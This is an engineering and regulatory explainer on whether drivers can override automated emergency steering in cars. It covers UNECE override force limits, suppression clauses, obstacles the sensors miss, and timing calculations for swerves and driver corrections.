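# When a driver cannot override automated emergency steering, and the obstacles the automation misses

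## How a car steers itself in an emergency and what overriding it means

Emergency steering is a short steering action that a car starts by itself to avoid a collision or make one less severe. It works alongside automatic emergency braking, which slows the car but keeps it on the same course. Steering around a stopped or slow obstacle can take less distance than stopping short of it. In *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System*, van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues (2022) therefore see the main benefit in cases where the sensors detect the danger too late for the car to brake in time, as when a pedestrian appears from behind a stationary object.

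The driver usually still has hands on the wheel and may see something that the sensors have missed. Under the 2008 text of the UN steering regulation on EUR-Lex, a driver can override steering assistance at all times by deliberate action, for example "to avoid an unforeseen object in the road". It is less clear whether a driver can do this in practice, because the override has to work against a motor in the last moments before a crash.

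### From the sensors to the road wheels

Emergency steering starts with sensing. CARIAD, the Volkswagen group's software company, describes in *Seconds that matter* (2026) a system for several Audi models that reads a front camera, a front radar and two front corner radars 50 times a second. From these readings the software builds an environment model, a continuously updated map of the obstacles, the course of the road and the lane markings. Every later step works from this map, so an object missing from it does not affect any of those steps.

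Van der Ploeg and colleagues, of the Dutch research organisation TNO and of Renault, describe the rest of the chain in a full design that they tried in simulation and on a test vehicle. Their software plans before an emergency arises. Once it has a target, it works out how sharply the car could turn at its present speed with the available tyre grip, and draws up a set of swerves that the car could physically follow. Each swerve goes out to one side and then straightens to run parallel to the road again. The software rejects every path that would leave the driveable space or hit a known object, ranks the rest by harshness and closeness to other objects, and keeps the best one as the escape path.

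The software decides when to act by comparing the time to collision, which is the time until the car would hit the obstacle, with the time needed to swerve clear. When the difference falls to a set warning time plus a margin, the car warns the driver. When only the margin is left, the car steers. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe this as the last possibility to evade. Waiting this long presumably prevents many needless swerves, but it also leaves very little time to correct a bad one.

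In most modern cars, an electric motor helps the driver turn the road wheels, ordinarily by adding to the torque (the turning effort) that the driver applies. In emergency steering, the motor applies torque even if the driver does not steer. If a mechanical shaft joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, the steering wheel turns as well. The driver and motor then act on the same mechanism, and their combined torque determines the direction of the road wheels, though some designs disconnect the driver during the manoeuvre. The TNO and Renault design also brakes individual wheels, because the brakes can start to turn the car sooner than the steering can.

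Van der Ploeg and colleagues treat the driver's steering as a disturbance for the controller to work around, not as information about the road. In their formula for turning the car with the brakes alone, the braking effort grows with the gap between the driver's steering angle and the angle the path requires. This is sensible if the driver has frozen, but wrong if the driver has seen an obstacle on the path. The design allows a cap on how hard the car corners, so that the driver can overrule the system after a failure, but the paper leaves the wider interaction with the driver out of scope. A production car therefore also needs logic that recognises a deliberate steering input and gives way to it.

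### Four kinds of system

Product names are a poor guide to what a car will do. CARIAD's Evasive Steering Assist starts by itself. Hyundai's *FCA Operation*, a manual page on avoiding forward collisions, describes a function of the same name that includes help for a driver who is already steering. It is more reliable to distinguish these functions by whether the car or the driver begins the steering, and which of them is driving at the time.

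Some cars only strengthen steering that the driver has begun. One example is Kia's *Emergency Steering (Driver steering assist)*, from a 2026 manual, which assists the driver's steering at roughly 40 to 85 km/h when the car risks hitting a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist ahead. Because the driver has already chosen the direction, the driver and the steering motor should seldom pull against each other.

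Emergency steering in the strict sense begins with the car. Kia's *Emergency Steering (Evasive steering assist)*, from the manual for the 2027 Telluride, describes such a function and sets narrow conditions for it:

- a speed of about 65 to 75 km/h on a straight road, with both lane markings detected;
- a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist ahead who is moving in the same or the opposite direction;
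- no risk of a secondary collision.

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) classifies this kind of steering as an Emergency Steering Function (ESF). The regulation comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose regulations many countries use to approve new cars. An ESF detects a potential collision with a vehicle in an adjacent lane or an obstacle in the car's path, then activates the steering for a limited time.

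A driver control assistance system (DCAS) steers and controls speed continuously while the driver supervises. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) leaves the driver responsible throughout and prohibits the system from limiting the driver's ability to intervene.

An automated lane keeping system (ALKS) goes further and performs the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers such systems up to 130 km/h and includes an emergency manoeuvre among their tasks. It also allows for a driver who is using an on-board screen for something other than driving. A driver who has to override an ALKS may therefore have only just looked up, whereas a DCAS driver is supposed to watch the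 road throughout.

### Override, deactivation and suppression

A driver overrides a system by making an input that takes priority over its steering for as long as the input lasts. The system need not switch off. UNECE Regulation No. 171 treats an override as temporary and lets a driver control assistance system (DCAS) stay active, provided that the driver's input has priority. Once the driver relaxes, the system can resume steering, so a driver who swerves briefly around an obstacle may then be pulled back towards the old path.

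Deactivating a system ends its control until it is activated again. Overriding a system often deactivates it too. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver who overrides an ALKS by steering also deactivates it, unless the system suppresses the input. During an emergency manoeuvre, however, UNECE allows deactivation to be delayed until the imminent risk of collision has passed. Other emergency functions, such as ESF, have to remain in operation when an ALKS deactivates, so the car can still steer itself after the driver has turned the ALKS off.

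The system can also suppress the driver's input, meaning that it reduces or ignores it. UNECE permits this in an ALKS when the system has detected an imminent collision risk that the input would cause. In CARIAD's function for Audi, by contrast, any active steering input overrides the function immediately, "even if this results in an accident". The two differ partly because the Audi function assists a person who is in charge of the car, while an ALKS has taken over the driving.

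The Telluride manual does not distinguish between overriding emergency steering and deactivating it. Kia warns that emergency steering may deactivate if the driver holds the wheel tightly or steers in the opposite direction. This cautions owners that the assistance can drop out, but does not guarantee that it will when a driver needs it to. A startled driver who merely grips the wheel could also cancel a correct swerve.

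### How an override fails

When a driver turns the wheel against the steering motor, the force needed at the rim to overcome the motor is called the override force, measured in newtons. If it is more than the driver can produce immediately, perhaps with one hand and in an awkward posture, the car stays on its path even though no software has blocked the driver's input. UNECE caps this force at 50 N for an emergency steering function (ESF). Using a weak motor does not fully solve the problem, because the motor must still turn the car when a passive driver's hands are resting on the wheel. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich ask how much torque a system can apply without endangering drivers or preventing them from overriding a manoeuvre that began in error.

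In other cases the wheel may turn easily without affecting the car's path. Suppression can have this effect, as can a decoupled design, in which the driver's turning does not reach the road wheels during the manoeuvre. The Munich researchers raise the possibility of a "shock period" in which a driver would probably react erratically, which is an argument for ignoring the driver on purpose. But an erratic jerk and a well-judged correction can produce much the same torque sensor readings, at least at first.

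Even with a light wheel and a direct connection, the driver's input is no use if it comes too late. The driver has to see the object, realise that the car is steering towards it and move the wheel, and the car then needs time and road to change course. If the system waits until the last moment when it can still evade, most of the available time is gone before the swerve begins. Resistance in the wheel can also delay the driver's input, because building up more force usually takes longer.

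These failures need different remedies, even though they look the same from outside the car, where the driver steered and the car still hit the object. Reducing the motor's torque makes a stiff wheel easier to turn but doesn't remove a suppression rule, and removing the suppression rule doesn't give the driver more time.

### The obstacle that the system has missed

An undetected obstacle is something in the car's path that the system has not sensed, or has sensed and wrongly dismissed. Here, the obstacle's location matters more than why the system missed it.

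The system does not steer around an object that its sensors have missed. If the object is in the car's original path, the lane-keeping assistance of a DCAS keeps the car heading towards it until the driver steers away. An ESF can make this worse. One of the uses UNECE lists for an ESF is to intervene when a driver starts to change lanes into the path of another vehicle, and it may then steer the car back into its original lane. If the driver was changing lanes to avoid an undetected object, the ESF steers the car back towards that object.

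If the missed obstacle lies in the escape path, the car leaves a safe, or at least known, course and steers into the obstacle. Van der Ploeg and colleagues assume that the driveable space and the moving objects around the car have already been measured. Their path check can reject only paths that meet a mapped object, so a path through an undetected object passes and may even rank as the best available. The Telluride's condition that there be no risk of a secondary collision has the same limit. If the sensors detect the object during the swerve, the TNO and Renault design can plan a new path or, if it finds none, abort. If they never detect it, only the driver is left to act.

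The following discussion of force, time and priority uses one example. A car is travelling at 80 km/h when its system detects a stopped vehicle ahead and begins to steer around it. The driver sees an object in the escape path that the system has not detected.

The example does not describe a single product. The Telluride's function would not start here, because it works at lower speeds and does not react to stopped vehicles. Under the 2018 text of Regulation No. 79, an ESF may not steer the car across a lane marking to avoid an obstacle ahead, so in a marked lane the example fits an ESF only if the stopped vehicle blocks just part of the lane. CARIAD illustrates its Audi function with a case like this, a parked car that juts into the road. UNECE also provides for an ALKS emergency manoeuvre that crosses a lane marking.

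The driver in the example has no obviously good option. Steering back points the car at the stopped vehicle, while steering further out may take it off the road or into other traffic. How much braking helps depends on the remaining distance. The system's map contains only the stopped vehicle and shows clear road where the object lies. Any logic that suppresses dangerous inputs would therefore classify steering back to miss the object as steering into a collision.

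## Finding the override rules that apply

A driver's legal power to override depends on which system is steering. Most of the rules come from UN regulations, under which an approval authority checks a vehicle design before cars of that type go on sale. Each regulation covers particular functions and has its own override clause. One car may carry several approvals, so the clause that applies to a turn of the wheel can change within seconds, for example when the car stops driving itself.

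### Identifying the regulation and its version

Four steps lead from a car to the clause that governs it:

1. Establish which function is steering when the driver turns the wheel. The product name does not settle this.
2. Find the approvals for that vehicle type. For an automated lane keeping system (ALKS), UNECE requires a mark on the vehicle. It consists of a circled E with a number for the country that granted the approval, then "157R", a dash and the approval number.
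3. Read the first two digits of the approval number. They give the series of amendments, which is the major version of the regulation that the design had to meet. An ALKS approved to the text that took effect in January 2023 has 01, and a driver control assistance system (DCAS) approved to the original Regulation No. 171 has 00.
4. Look up that version in UNECE's status document, TRANS/WP.29/343, which gives its date of entry into force and any later series.

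An investigator has to read the version of a regulation that the car was built to, which may not be the current one. For example, the 03 and 04 series of Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, were still changing in September 2025, when Korea's *Proposal for defining pre-condition on the test of steering control effort* (2025) accompanied a package of amendments to both.

Lane-keeping and lane-changing functions approved under UN Regulation No. 79 stay outside Regulation No. 171 even if the car also controls its own speed. But if the manufacturer declares such a function to be part of a DCAS, No. 171 applies as well. Two cars that behave alike on the road may therefore be subject to different rules, and only the manufacturer's declaration shows which ones the designers had to meet.

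The rule that applies can also change during a single event. While an ALKS is active, the manufacturer's own override threshold applies. If the driver turns it off and an Emergency Steering Function (ESF) then intervenes, No. 79 applies, with its fixed limit on the force needed to override.

The table compares the override clauses. It includes the Category C lane change, a No. 79 function in which the car changes lanes after the driver switches on the indicator.

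| Function and regulation | When driver steering overrides | Numerical limit | Exceptions | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESF: UNECE No. 79, 03 series | At any time, by deliberate action | 50 N | None in the ESF clauses | How the design keeps the force within 50 N; vehicle tests |
| Category C lane change: UNECE No. 79, 03 series | On any steering input | 50 N | None in the override clause | How the driver overrides or cancels; vehicle tests |
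| ALKS: UNECE No. 157, 01 series | When the input passes a threshold of force and duration | None; the manufacturer sets the threshold | Suppression if the input creates a detected, imminent collision risk; separate strategies after a severe failure | The thresholds and the reasons for varying them |
| DCAS: UNECE No. 171, original version | At any time, on any steering input | 50 N | None in the override clause; small corrections may leave the assistance running | That the driver can control the system's actions, allowing for reaction time; audit and physical tests |

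### What Regulation No. 79 requires of emergency steering

The ESF rules are in a regulation that predates the function. The driver's right to override steering assistance to avoid an unforeseen object appears in the introduction to UNECE's *Regulation No 79 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2008). The introduction explains the regulation's purpose, and a car cannot be tested against it.

Paragraph 5.1.6 requires designers to ensure that the driver may override the function "at any time and by deliberate action". OICA, the international association of car makers, quoted this requirement in a working group discussion recorded in *Consolidated draft amendment to enable the approval of ACSF*, from GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of papers on vehicle regulation. The word "deliberate" allows designers to filter out a knock from a knee or a sleeve, but it doesn't specify how to distinguish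 a knock from the first tenth of a second of a real correction.

UNECE added the ESF clauses, with their 50 N limit, beneath this paragraph in 2018. The clauses contain no exception for a driver whose input looks dangerous. In the running example, the driver of a car with an ESF must be able to turn the wheel in either direction with 50 N or less, including back towards the stopped vehicle.

The clauses do not define what counts as overriding the system. They set no angle that the road wheels must reach, no time limit for reaching it and no length of time for which the driver must keep applying force. A system might yield by a degree or two at 50 N and give way completely only at 80 N, and its manufacturer could still argue that it complies. A specification should therefore pair the force with a required steering response, such as the path the car must follow while the driver applies 50 N.

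There is also no requirement about time, so an ESF that acts too late for the driver to respond can still comply.

UNECE does limit the swerve itself, and so limits how far the car can go wrong before the driver responds:

- The system may start only when it has detected a risk of collision, and it must monitor its surroundings for as long as it is active.
- The manoeuvre must not take the car off the road or lead it to collide with another road user.
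- The manoeuvre must not take the car across a lane marking, except to return it to its original lane when the intervention begins during a lane change or an unintended drift.
- Where a marking is absent on one or both sides, the system may intervene once and may move the car no more than 0.75 m towards the unmarked side. The measurement uses a fixed point on the front of the car, at the start and the end of the intervention.

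The lane-change exception matters for overriding because a driver changing lanes is already steering on purpose when the system begins to steer the other way. The collision clause protects only road users, so hitting a fallen load or a loose wheel in the escape path would not breach it.

An ESF must give an optical warning together with a sound or a vibration no later than the start of the intervention, so the driver may get no advance notice. UNECE also accepts the signals of other systems, such as the forward collision warning, as sufficient. A driver who hears a familiar collision chime may expect the car to brake and has no reason to expect the steering wheel to move.

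Before approval, the manufacturer must tell the technical service, which examines the design for the authority, when the ESF operates, how it detects a collision risk, and how the design keeps the overriding force within 50 N. The ESF must also pass vehicle tests. The proof required for the ban on hitting other road users is weaker. Until uniform test procedures exist, the manufacturer supplies documents and supporting evidence, then discusses and agrees with the technical service whether these are enough.

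### Converting 50 N into torque

Regulation No. 79 limits a force, but steering engineers work in torque. UNECE defines steering control effort as the force applied to the steering control in order to steer the vehicle. The torque is that force multiplied by its distance from the centre of the wheel. For an assumed rim radius of 0.19 m:

50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 N·m

The driver can supply this torque by pushing along the rim with one hand at 50 N, or with two hands on opposite sides at 25 N each. These forces are enough only if the driver pushes in the direction the rim turns. A driver who pushes 30 degrees away from that direction needs about 58 N for the same torque, and one who holds a spoke 0.10 m from the centre needs 95 N.

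The result also depends on which radius the engineer uses. UNECE defines the nominal radius of a steering wheel as the shortest distance from its centre to the outer edge of the rim. On a wheel with a flattened bottom, this is less than the distance to the top. Suppose a supplier uses 0.19 m and lets the system resist with 9.5 N·m. If the shortest radius is 0.17 m, a driver pushing there needs 56 N, which exceeds the 50 N limit. Using the shortest radius gives a safer design torque of 8.5 N·m.

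This conversion is now part of how authorities check the limit. In a 2020 supplement to the 03 series, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE proposed letting testers measure the overriding force with a sensor inside the car or an external device such as a steering robot. Steering sensors generally measure torque, so someone has to choose a radius before comparing the reading with 50 N, and the test report should state that radius.

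### Where the limit came from

The number came from an effort to replace vague wording. In 2016 a UNECE working group was drafting rules for automatically commanded steering functions (ACSF), the regulation's term for steering that the car carries out continuously by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver override of ACSF systems* (2016) summarises a proposal the group received that April to refine the wording on override by deliberate action. The group's draft at the time also required designers to suppress "excessive intervention" by the steering, such as excessive torque, so that the driver could still steer, but it gave no figure. In June, OICA asked for objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016).

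At its eighth meeting, in Stockholm, the working group decided to remove every function that helps to avoid a collision from the definition of corrective steering, which covers brief adjustments that keep a car stable or on its course. It planned to define the emergency steering function (ESF) as a separate category in a second phase of its work. OICA's *Emergency Steering Function (ESF)* (2016) proposed a text that September so that such systems could get approval.

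The papers that bear directly on force date from 2017, and UNECE documents from that year allow a rough chronology:

- On 9 June, Korea submitted a paper on the steering effort required to override ESF and one kind of automated lane change.
- On 29 August, OICA and CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, submitted a bench study of a 50 N overriding force.
- On 21 November, OICA submitted a further paper on the maximum allowable override force.
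- On 11 December, proposals to add ESF to Regulation No. 79 went to the working party above the group.

The 03 series, with the 50 N limit for ESF, took effect on 16 October 2018.

In the bench study, all the participants agreed that they could easily handle 50 N, and OICA concluded that the force suited every category of corrective, automatically commanded and emergency steering. This is thin evidence for such a widely used limit. The study appears to have started from 50 N and tested whether people found it acceptable, so it could hardly show that 30 N would be too low or 70 N too high. People at a test bench also know they are about to push against a wheel, unlike a driver in a sudden swerve. Car makers and suppliers ran the study, and a higher limit gives them more design freedom. However, the limit applies to everyone and is simple to check, and the Korean paper shows that at least one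 government also looked at the question.

The 50 N limit is best read as an upper bound that regulators and industry could agree on, not as a measurement of how much force a startled driver can apply. A designer who wants the override to work in an emergency therefore has reason to aim below it.

### Automated lane keeping and the right to override "at any time"

The introduction to Regulation No. 157 states that the driver can override the ALKS at any time. This is hard to reconcile with three later clauses, which set conditions for when the driver's steering takes effect, when it switches the system off and when the system may ignore it.

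The first of them, paragraph 6.3.1, gives the driver's steering priority once it exceeds a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override. UNECE does not set values for this threshold, so the manufacturer specifies a force and a duration and must justify them to the technical service. At 130 km/h, the highest speed at which an ALKS may operate, the car travels 3.6 m for each tenth of a second that the driver must hold that force.

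The threshold must also vary with the driver's attentiveness. The system deems a driver attentive if it confirms at least one of the following: the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the mirrors, or is moving their head mainly towards the driving task. UNECE does not state which way the threshold should move, though presumably it is lower for an attentive driver. If so, a driver who is watching the road and sees the obstacle early should find it easier to take over. A driver who looks up from a screen into an emergency has the least time to spare, but may face the higher threshold until the system has confirmed where they are looking.

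Paragraph 6.2.5.3 lets the ALKS delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. Another clause forbids the ALKS to end an emergency manoeuvre unless the risk has disappeared or the driver has deactivated the system. Together, these clauses allow a design in which the driver's attempt to deactivate the ALKS has no effect until the danger is over. They do not by themselves block an override, so a driver could in principle steer the car out of the manoeuvre while the ALKS remains switched on. The design determines what happens when the driver then eases off the steering, and a specification should define this.

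The third clause, 6.3.6, goes furthest, because it is the one that permits suppression. Each part of its wording matters:

- The risk has to be imminent, which UNECE defines as a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid.
- The system has to have detected the risk. A danger that only the driver can see does not count.
- The risk has to come from the driver's input. The danger that caused the car to swerve in the first place is not enough.
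- The clause covers any control, so it extends to the brake and accelerator pedals as well as the steering wheel.

The definition of an imminent risk covers more situations than the everyday meaning of "imminent" does. A car at 80 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 49 m to stop, not counting any delay before the brakes act. A stopped vehicle closer than that is an imminent collision risk if the car is heading for it. At 130 km/h the distance is about 130 m, or 3.6 seconds of travel at that speed.

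In the running example, with an ALKS in control, the driver's legal power to override under this regulation depends on which way the driver steers. The system swerves late, so the stopped vehicle is probably well inside 49 m, and the system may therefore suppress an attempt to steer back towards it. If the driver steers further away from the vehicle, the system may lawfully suppress the input only if it has detected something to hit on that side too, such as a barrier or a car in the next lane. Otherwise, the ordinary threshold applies and the driver's input should prevail.

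According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time. Clause 6.3.6 opens by setting aside the ordinary override paragraphs, so its drafters plainly meant it as an exception to them. Because the introduction only describes the regulation in general terms and contains no test of its own, the natural reading is that the exception prevails and a manufacturer that uses it within its limits complies. Even so, someone is likely to cite the introduction in a dispute after a crash. An owner's handbook that promises override at any time would create the same difficulty, so a manufacturer whose ALKS suppresses driver inputs should disclose this in the handbook.

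UNECE lets a manufacturer build an ALKS that always yields to driver input above the threshold, so suppressing that input is the manufacturer's choice. The manufacturer may declare different override and deactivation strategies for severe failures of the car or the ALKS, and the technical service assesses whether they return control to the driver safely.

### Driver assistance under Regulation No. 171

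The law is simpler for a DCAS because the driver remains responsible throughout. UNECE requires that the driver be able to override or deactivate the system safely at any time. Any steering input by the driver must override the system's steering, with an effort of no more than 50 N. Unlike the ALKS rules, the override clause does not provide for suppressing the driver's input.

The most useful addition is a requirement on controllability, which UNECE defines as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided when a hazardous condition occurs. The system's actions must remain controllable by the driver, including those that follow a failure or result from reaching the system's limits. The design must allow for the driver's potential reaction time, so that the driver can intervene safely at any point, such as mid-manoeuvre. A DCAS that steers too abruptly for an attentive driver to respond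 in time therefore fails this requirement, even if overriding the steering takes only 10 N of force.

UNECE suggests several ways to achieve this, including limiting the system's steering output, adjusting the car's position in the lane and monitoring the driver. It also limits how suddenly the system may move the car sideways in ordinary lane keeping and lane changes. Averaged over half a second, sideways acceleration must not change faster than 5 m/s³. The ESF clauses contain no such limit. This is understandable for a last-moment swerve, but it makes the swerve harder to correct.

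The wording of each clause shows how strong the duty is and what kind of evidence will satisfy it. UNECE explains in its introduction that "shall" marks a requirement the system must always meet, "shall aim to" one it may not manage in every circumstance, and "shall be designed to" one that assessors check mainly by examining the design. The driver's priority in steering is a plain "shall". Controllability is a "shall be designed to" requirement, so the approval authority will look at the manufacturer's reasoning as well as test results. Avoiding a collision the system has detected is only a "shall aim to" requirement, so the wording favours the driver when that aim conflicts with the driver's steering.

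The system may let the driver make a minor adjustment, such as steering around a pothole, while it continues to assist. The regulation also gives no figure for when the driver's steering stops counting as minor, which matters if the driver is trying to avoid an obstacle the system has not detected.

A DCAS car may also have separate emergency functions that can intervene while the DCAS is active. The manufacturer must document which system takes priority and how control passes between them. After an incident, this document is the first to request, because it shows whether the driver was pushing against the DCAS or an ESF. The manufacturer must also give owners free information that a non-specialist can understand, including how to override the system.

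ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/86 proposes a 02 series of Regulation No. 171. Its document number shows that the text was put before WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, not that it is in force. The original Regulation No. 171 came from a 2024 document and took effect on 22 September 2024, but the 01 series of Regulation No. 157 came from a 2022 document and took effect only in January 2023. WP.29 could therefore vote for the 02 series in 2026 without it applying by the end of the year. Until the status document gives a date of entry into force, a designer should use the proposal as a guide to future requirements and work to the series already in force.

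### Other rules to check

Several other laws and drafts also affect overriding. Some were still changing in 2025 and 2026, so their status in late 2026 needs to be confirmed with the issuing body before anyone relies on them.

UN Regulation No. 178 covers emergency lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back before it leaves its lane. This overlaps with one of the uses listed for an ESF, so the reader needs the approval documents to tell which regulation covers a particular function. In the European Union, the General Safety Regulation of 2019 separately requires that the driver be able to override an emergency lane-keeping system. The points to check in No. 178 are its force limit and any exception to it.

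UNECE has also been preparing a regulation on automated driving systems in general, and had planned a vote for June 2026. No. 157 covers only one type of system. Some vehicles under the new regulation may carry no driver, so its rules need not assume that a person can take the wheel. For a vehicle that still has a steering wheel, the questions are whether the text gives the driver's input priority and whether it keeps the suppression clause from No. 157.

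China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance in September 2025. The term covers systems that steer and control speed together under the driver's supervision, much like a DCAS. A designer should look for the final text and check its start date and override limit, which may not be 50 N. Chinese national standards marked GB in their titles are mandatory, while those marked GB/T are recommendations.

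In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards instead of obtaining type approval. As of 2025, none of those standards set a maximum force for overriding automated steering. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, can still seek a recall if a stiff wheel amounts to a safety defect. UN test methods are not binding there, but they can be useful as evidence in a defect case. A test report in NHTSA's files, for instance, sets out a steering protocol taken from Regulation No. 79. A US manufacturer that adopts 50 N as its own limit is following good practice elsewhere, but the limit does not give it a federal safe harbour.

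The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic binds the states that have joined it, and its traditional rule is that drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times. An amendment in force since 2016 accepts systems that influence driving if they conform to the international vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off. An ALKS that suppresses a dangerous input within the terms of Regulation No. 157 can meet the first condition, so the convention does not obviously forbid it. A system with no UN approval qualifies only if the driver can override it or switch it off. A further amendment, in force since 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national law.

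The text of Germany's Road Traffic Act is stricter. Since 2017 it has required that drivers be able to manually override or deactivate a highly or fully automated driving function at any time. The function must also conform to the applicable international rules or hold an EU approval. An ALKS that delays deactivation or suppresses steering may satisfy Regulation No. 157, but it may be unclear whether it meets the German "at any time" requirement. One argument is that the act requires override or deactivation, so a system may delay deactivation as long as override still works. That argument is weaker if the system also suppresses the driver's steering during the delay, as the driver in the running example could face. A manufacturer that plans to sell such a design in Germany should get a legal opinion before it finalizes the suppression logic.

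## Calculating whether the driver has time to override

A car can meet the 50 N limit and still leave the driver no time to override the steering. To check this, a designer or investigator compares the time left before the car reaches the obstacle with the time the driver needs to change the car's path. Simple mechanics gives a fair estimate of the time left, but the driver's delay has to be measured in experiments and varies much more.

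### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Take the stopped vehicle in the running example, and assume that the car approaches it at a constant speed v. If the brakes slow the car at a constant rate a_b, it needs a distance of v²/(2a_b) to stop. Dividing that distance by the approach speed gives the time before impact at which braking must begin:

last moment to brake = v / (2a_b)

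At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), with hard braking of 8 m/s², this is 1.39 s, or 31 m. The formula assumes that full braking force is available instantly.

For steering, the important distance is how far the car must move sideways. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives a formula for the sideways (lateral) acceleration that a driver needs to evade a collision. For a car heading straight at a stationary vehicle, it reduces to 2y/t², where y is the sidestep and t the time to collision. Turned round, with a_y as the lateral acceleration, it becomes:

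last moment to steer = √(2y / a_y)

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates y, the sideways distance the car must move, by adding a safety margin to half the combined width of the two vehicles. If both cars are 1.85 m wide and directly in line, and the margin is 0.15 m, the car must move 2 m. At a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², steering must begin 0.89 s before impact, when the car is 20 m away. If the stopped vehicle is only partly in the car's path and moving 1 m is enough, steering can begin 0.63 s before impact, at 14 m.

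In the example, a system that steers can wait half a second longer than one that brakes. The last moment to brake gets earlier as speed rises, while the last moment to steer stays the same. Steering can therefore start later than braking at speeds above v = 2a_b√(2y/a_y), which here is 14.3 m/s, or roughly 51 km/h.

Automated steering can wait even longer when the car only has to move a short distance sideways. In a simulation at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the system of van der Ploeg and colleagues began to swerve around a crossing pedestrian 0.42 s before it would have hit them. Even braking at 11 m/s² would have had to begin 0.91 s before impact to avoid the collision.

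### What a late override achieves

Suppose the system accelerates the car sideways at a_y, and the driver's correction takes effect after a time t, reversing the acceleration at equal strength. By then the car has moved ½a_y·t² sideways and is moving sideways at a speed of a_y·t. Cancelling that speed takes another t seconds, in which the car moves another ½a_y·t². The total is:

sideways travel before the motion stops = a_y·t²

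By the time the car draws level with the stopped vehicle, 0.89 s after the swerve began, the override has shifted it by a_y·(0.89 − t)² from where it would otherwise have been.

| Override takes effect after | Sideways travel before the motion stops | Shift in position when level with the stopped vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.45 m | 1.77 m |
| 0.6 s | 1.80 m | 0.43 m |
| 0.9 s | 4.05 m | None |

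If the driver's correction takes effect at 0.3 s and the driver keeps steering back, the car almost returns to its original line and hits the stopped vehicle nearly head-on. If the correction takes effect at 0.6 s, it moves the car far enough to clip the stopped vehicle, which the car would otherwise have cleared, but may not move it far enough to miss the undetected object beside that vehicle. By 0.9 s, the car has already reached both the vehicle and the object.

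Braking can at least reduce the speed of impact. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² from the moment the swerve begins, it hits the obstacle at 48 km/h after covering the remaining 20 m. If braking starts 0.6 s later, it hits at 71 km/h. Both speeds would be slightly higher in practice, because a cornering tyre has less grip left for braking.

### How a real swerve differs from the formulas

The steering formula covers moving the car 2 m sideways but not straightening it. After those 2 m, the car is still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s and needs another 2 m to stop its sideways motion. Few roads have that much room, so a real swerve is S-shaped, with a second curve that straightens the car.

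If the lateral acceleration reverses halfway, so that the car is parallel to its original path once it has moved 2 m sideways, the swerve takes 2√(y/a_y), or 1.26 s. It must start 28 m before the obstacle, only 3 m closer than braking must, and steering can start later than braking only above about 73 km/h. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a smoother path, based on a fifth-order polynomial, which starts and ends with no lateral velocity or acceleration. With the same 5 m/s² peak, this path takes 1.52 s and 34 m, a longer distance than braking needs.

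Real systems fall somewhere in this range. Van der Ploeg and colleagues calculate when the car would finish straightening, then subtract a tunable amount because the car may clear the obstacle before then. An investigator therefore needs the actual trigger setting, because the same sidestep and peak acceleration are consistent with any time from 0.89 to 1.52 s.

The S-shape also changes the effect of a late override. In a 2 m swerve lasting 1.26 s, the system itself begins to steer back after 0.63 s, so a driver who steers back at 0.9 s is pushing in the same direction as the motor. A controller that works properly would stop at 2 m, so the 4.05 m in the table describes a wide swerve or a fault. But a prototype may overshoot. In a test at 65 km/h, the steering-only version of the van der Ploeg design was meant to move one lane across but moved two, which its designers attributed to a poorly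 tuned controller.

Steering and tyres also take time to respond, as the same tests showed. Suppose lateral acceleration takes 0.3 s to build up. The last moment to steer then moves from 0.89 s to 1.04 s before impact. The lag affects the driver's correction more, because the car has to go from full acceleration one way to full acceleration the other way, which takes 0.6 s at the same rate. A correction that begins 0.6 s into the swerve now lets the car travel about 2.7 m sideways instead of 1.8 m. Designers can start the swerve earlier to allow for its lag, but the driver's correction gets no such allowance.

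Assuming that the driver reverses the swerve at full strength is also generous. Van der Ploeg and colleagues make the second curve gentler than the first, because a violent reversal can make the rear of the car slide. Ordinary drivers probably corner less hard too. In a track test described below, unassisted drivers reached an average peak lateral acceleration of 3.35 m/s². If the driver reverses a 5 m/s² swerve at that rate after 0.6 s, the car travels 2.2 m sideways, even with no lag.

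Finally, the formulas treat the car as a block that slides sideways without turning. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) tracks the car's front corner instead, which matters when the margin is a few centimetres.

### Where the driver's time goes

Experiments rarely separate the four parts of the driver's delay: seeing the object, understanding that the car is heading for it, gripping the wheel and building up torque. Most measure the time from a warning or an event to some later action, so adding their figures would count some of the delay twice.

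A driver who is already steering can react quickly to something large and obvious. In *Evaluation of an Evasive Manoeuvre Assistance System at Imminent Side Collisions*, Yang, Jonasson and colleagues (2016) had Volvo employees drive at 80 km/h while reading numbers off a small screen. A large box then tipped into the lane about 22 m ahead, roughly one second away. The 13 drivers without assistance had turned the wheel 15 degrees after 0.57 s, apparently counted from the box's release, and five of them hit the box. Another 13 drivers had a system that added up to 2.5 N·m of torque in the direction they were already steering and braked the inner wheels. They reached 15 degrees after 0.37 s, and one of them scraped the box. If a motor that helps the driver saves 0.2 s, one that pushes the other way presumably adds some delay.

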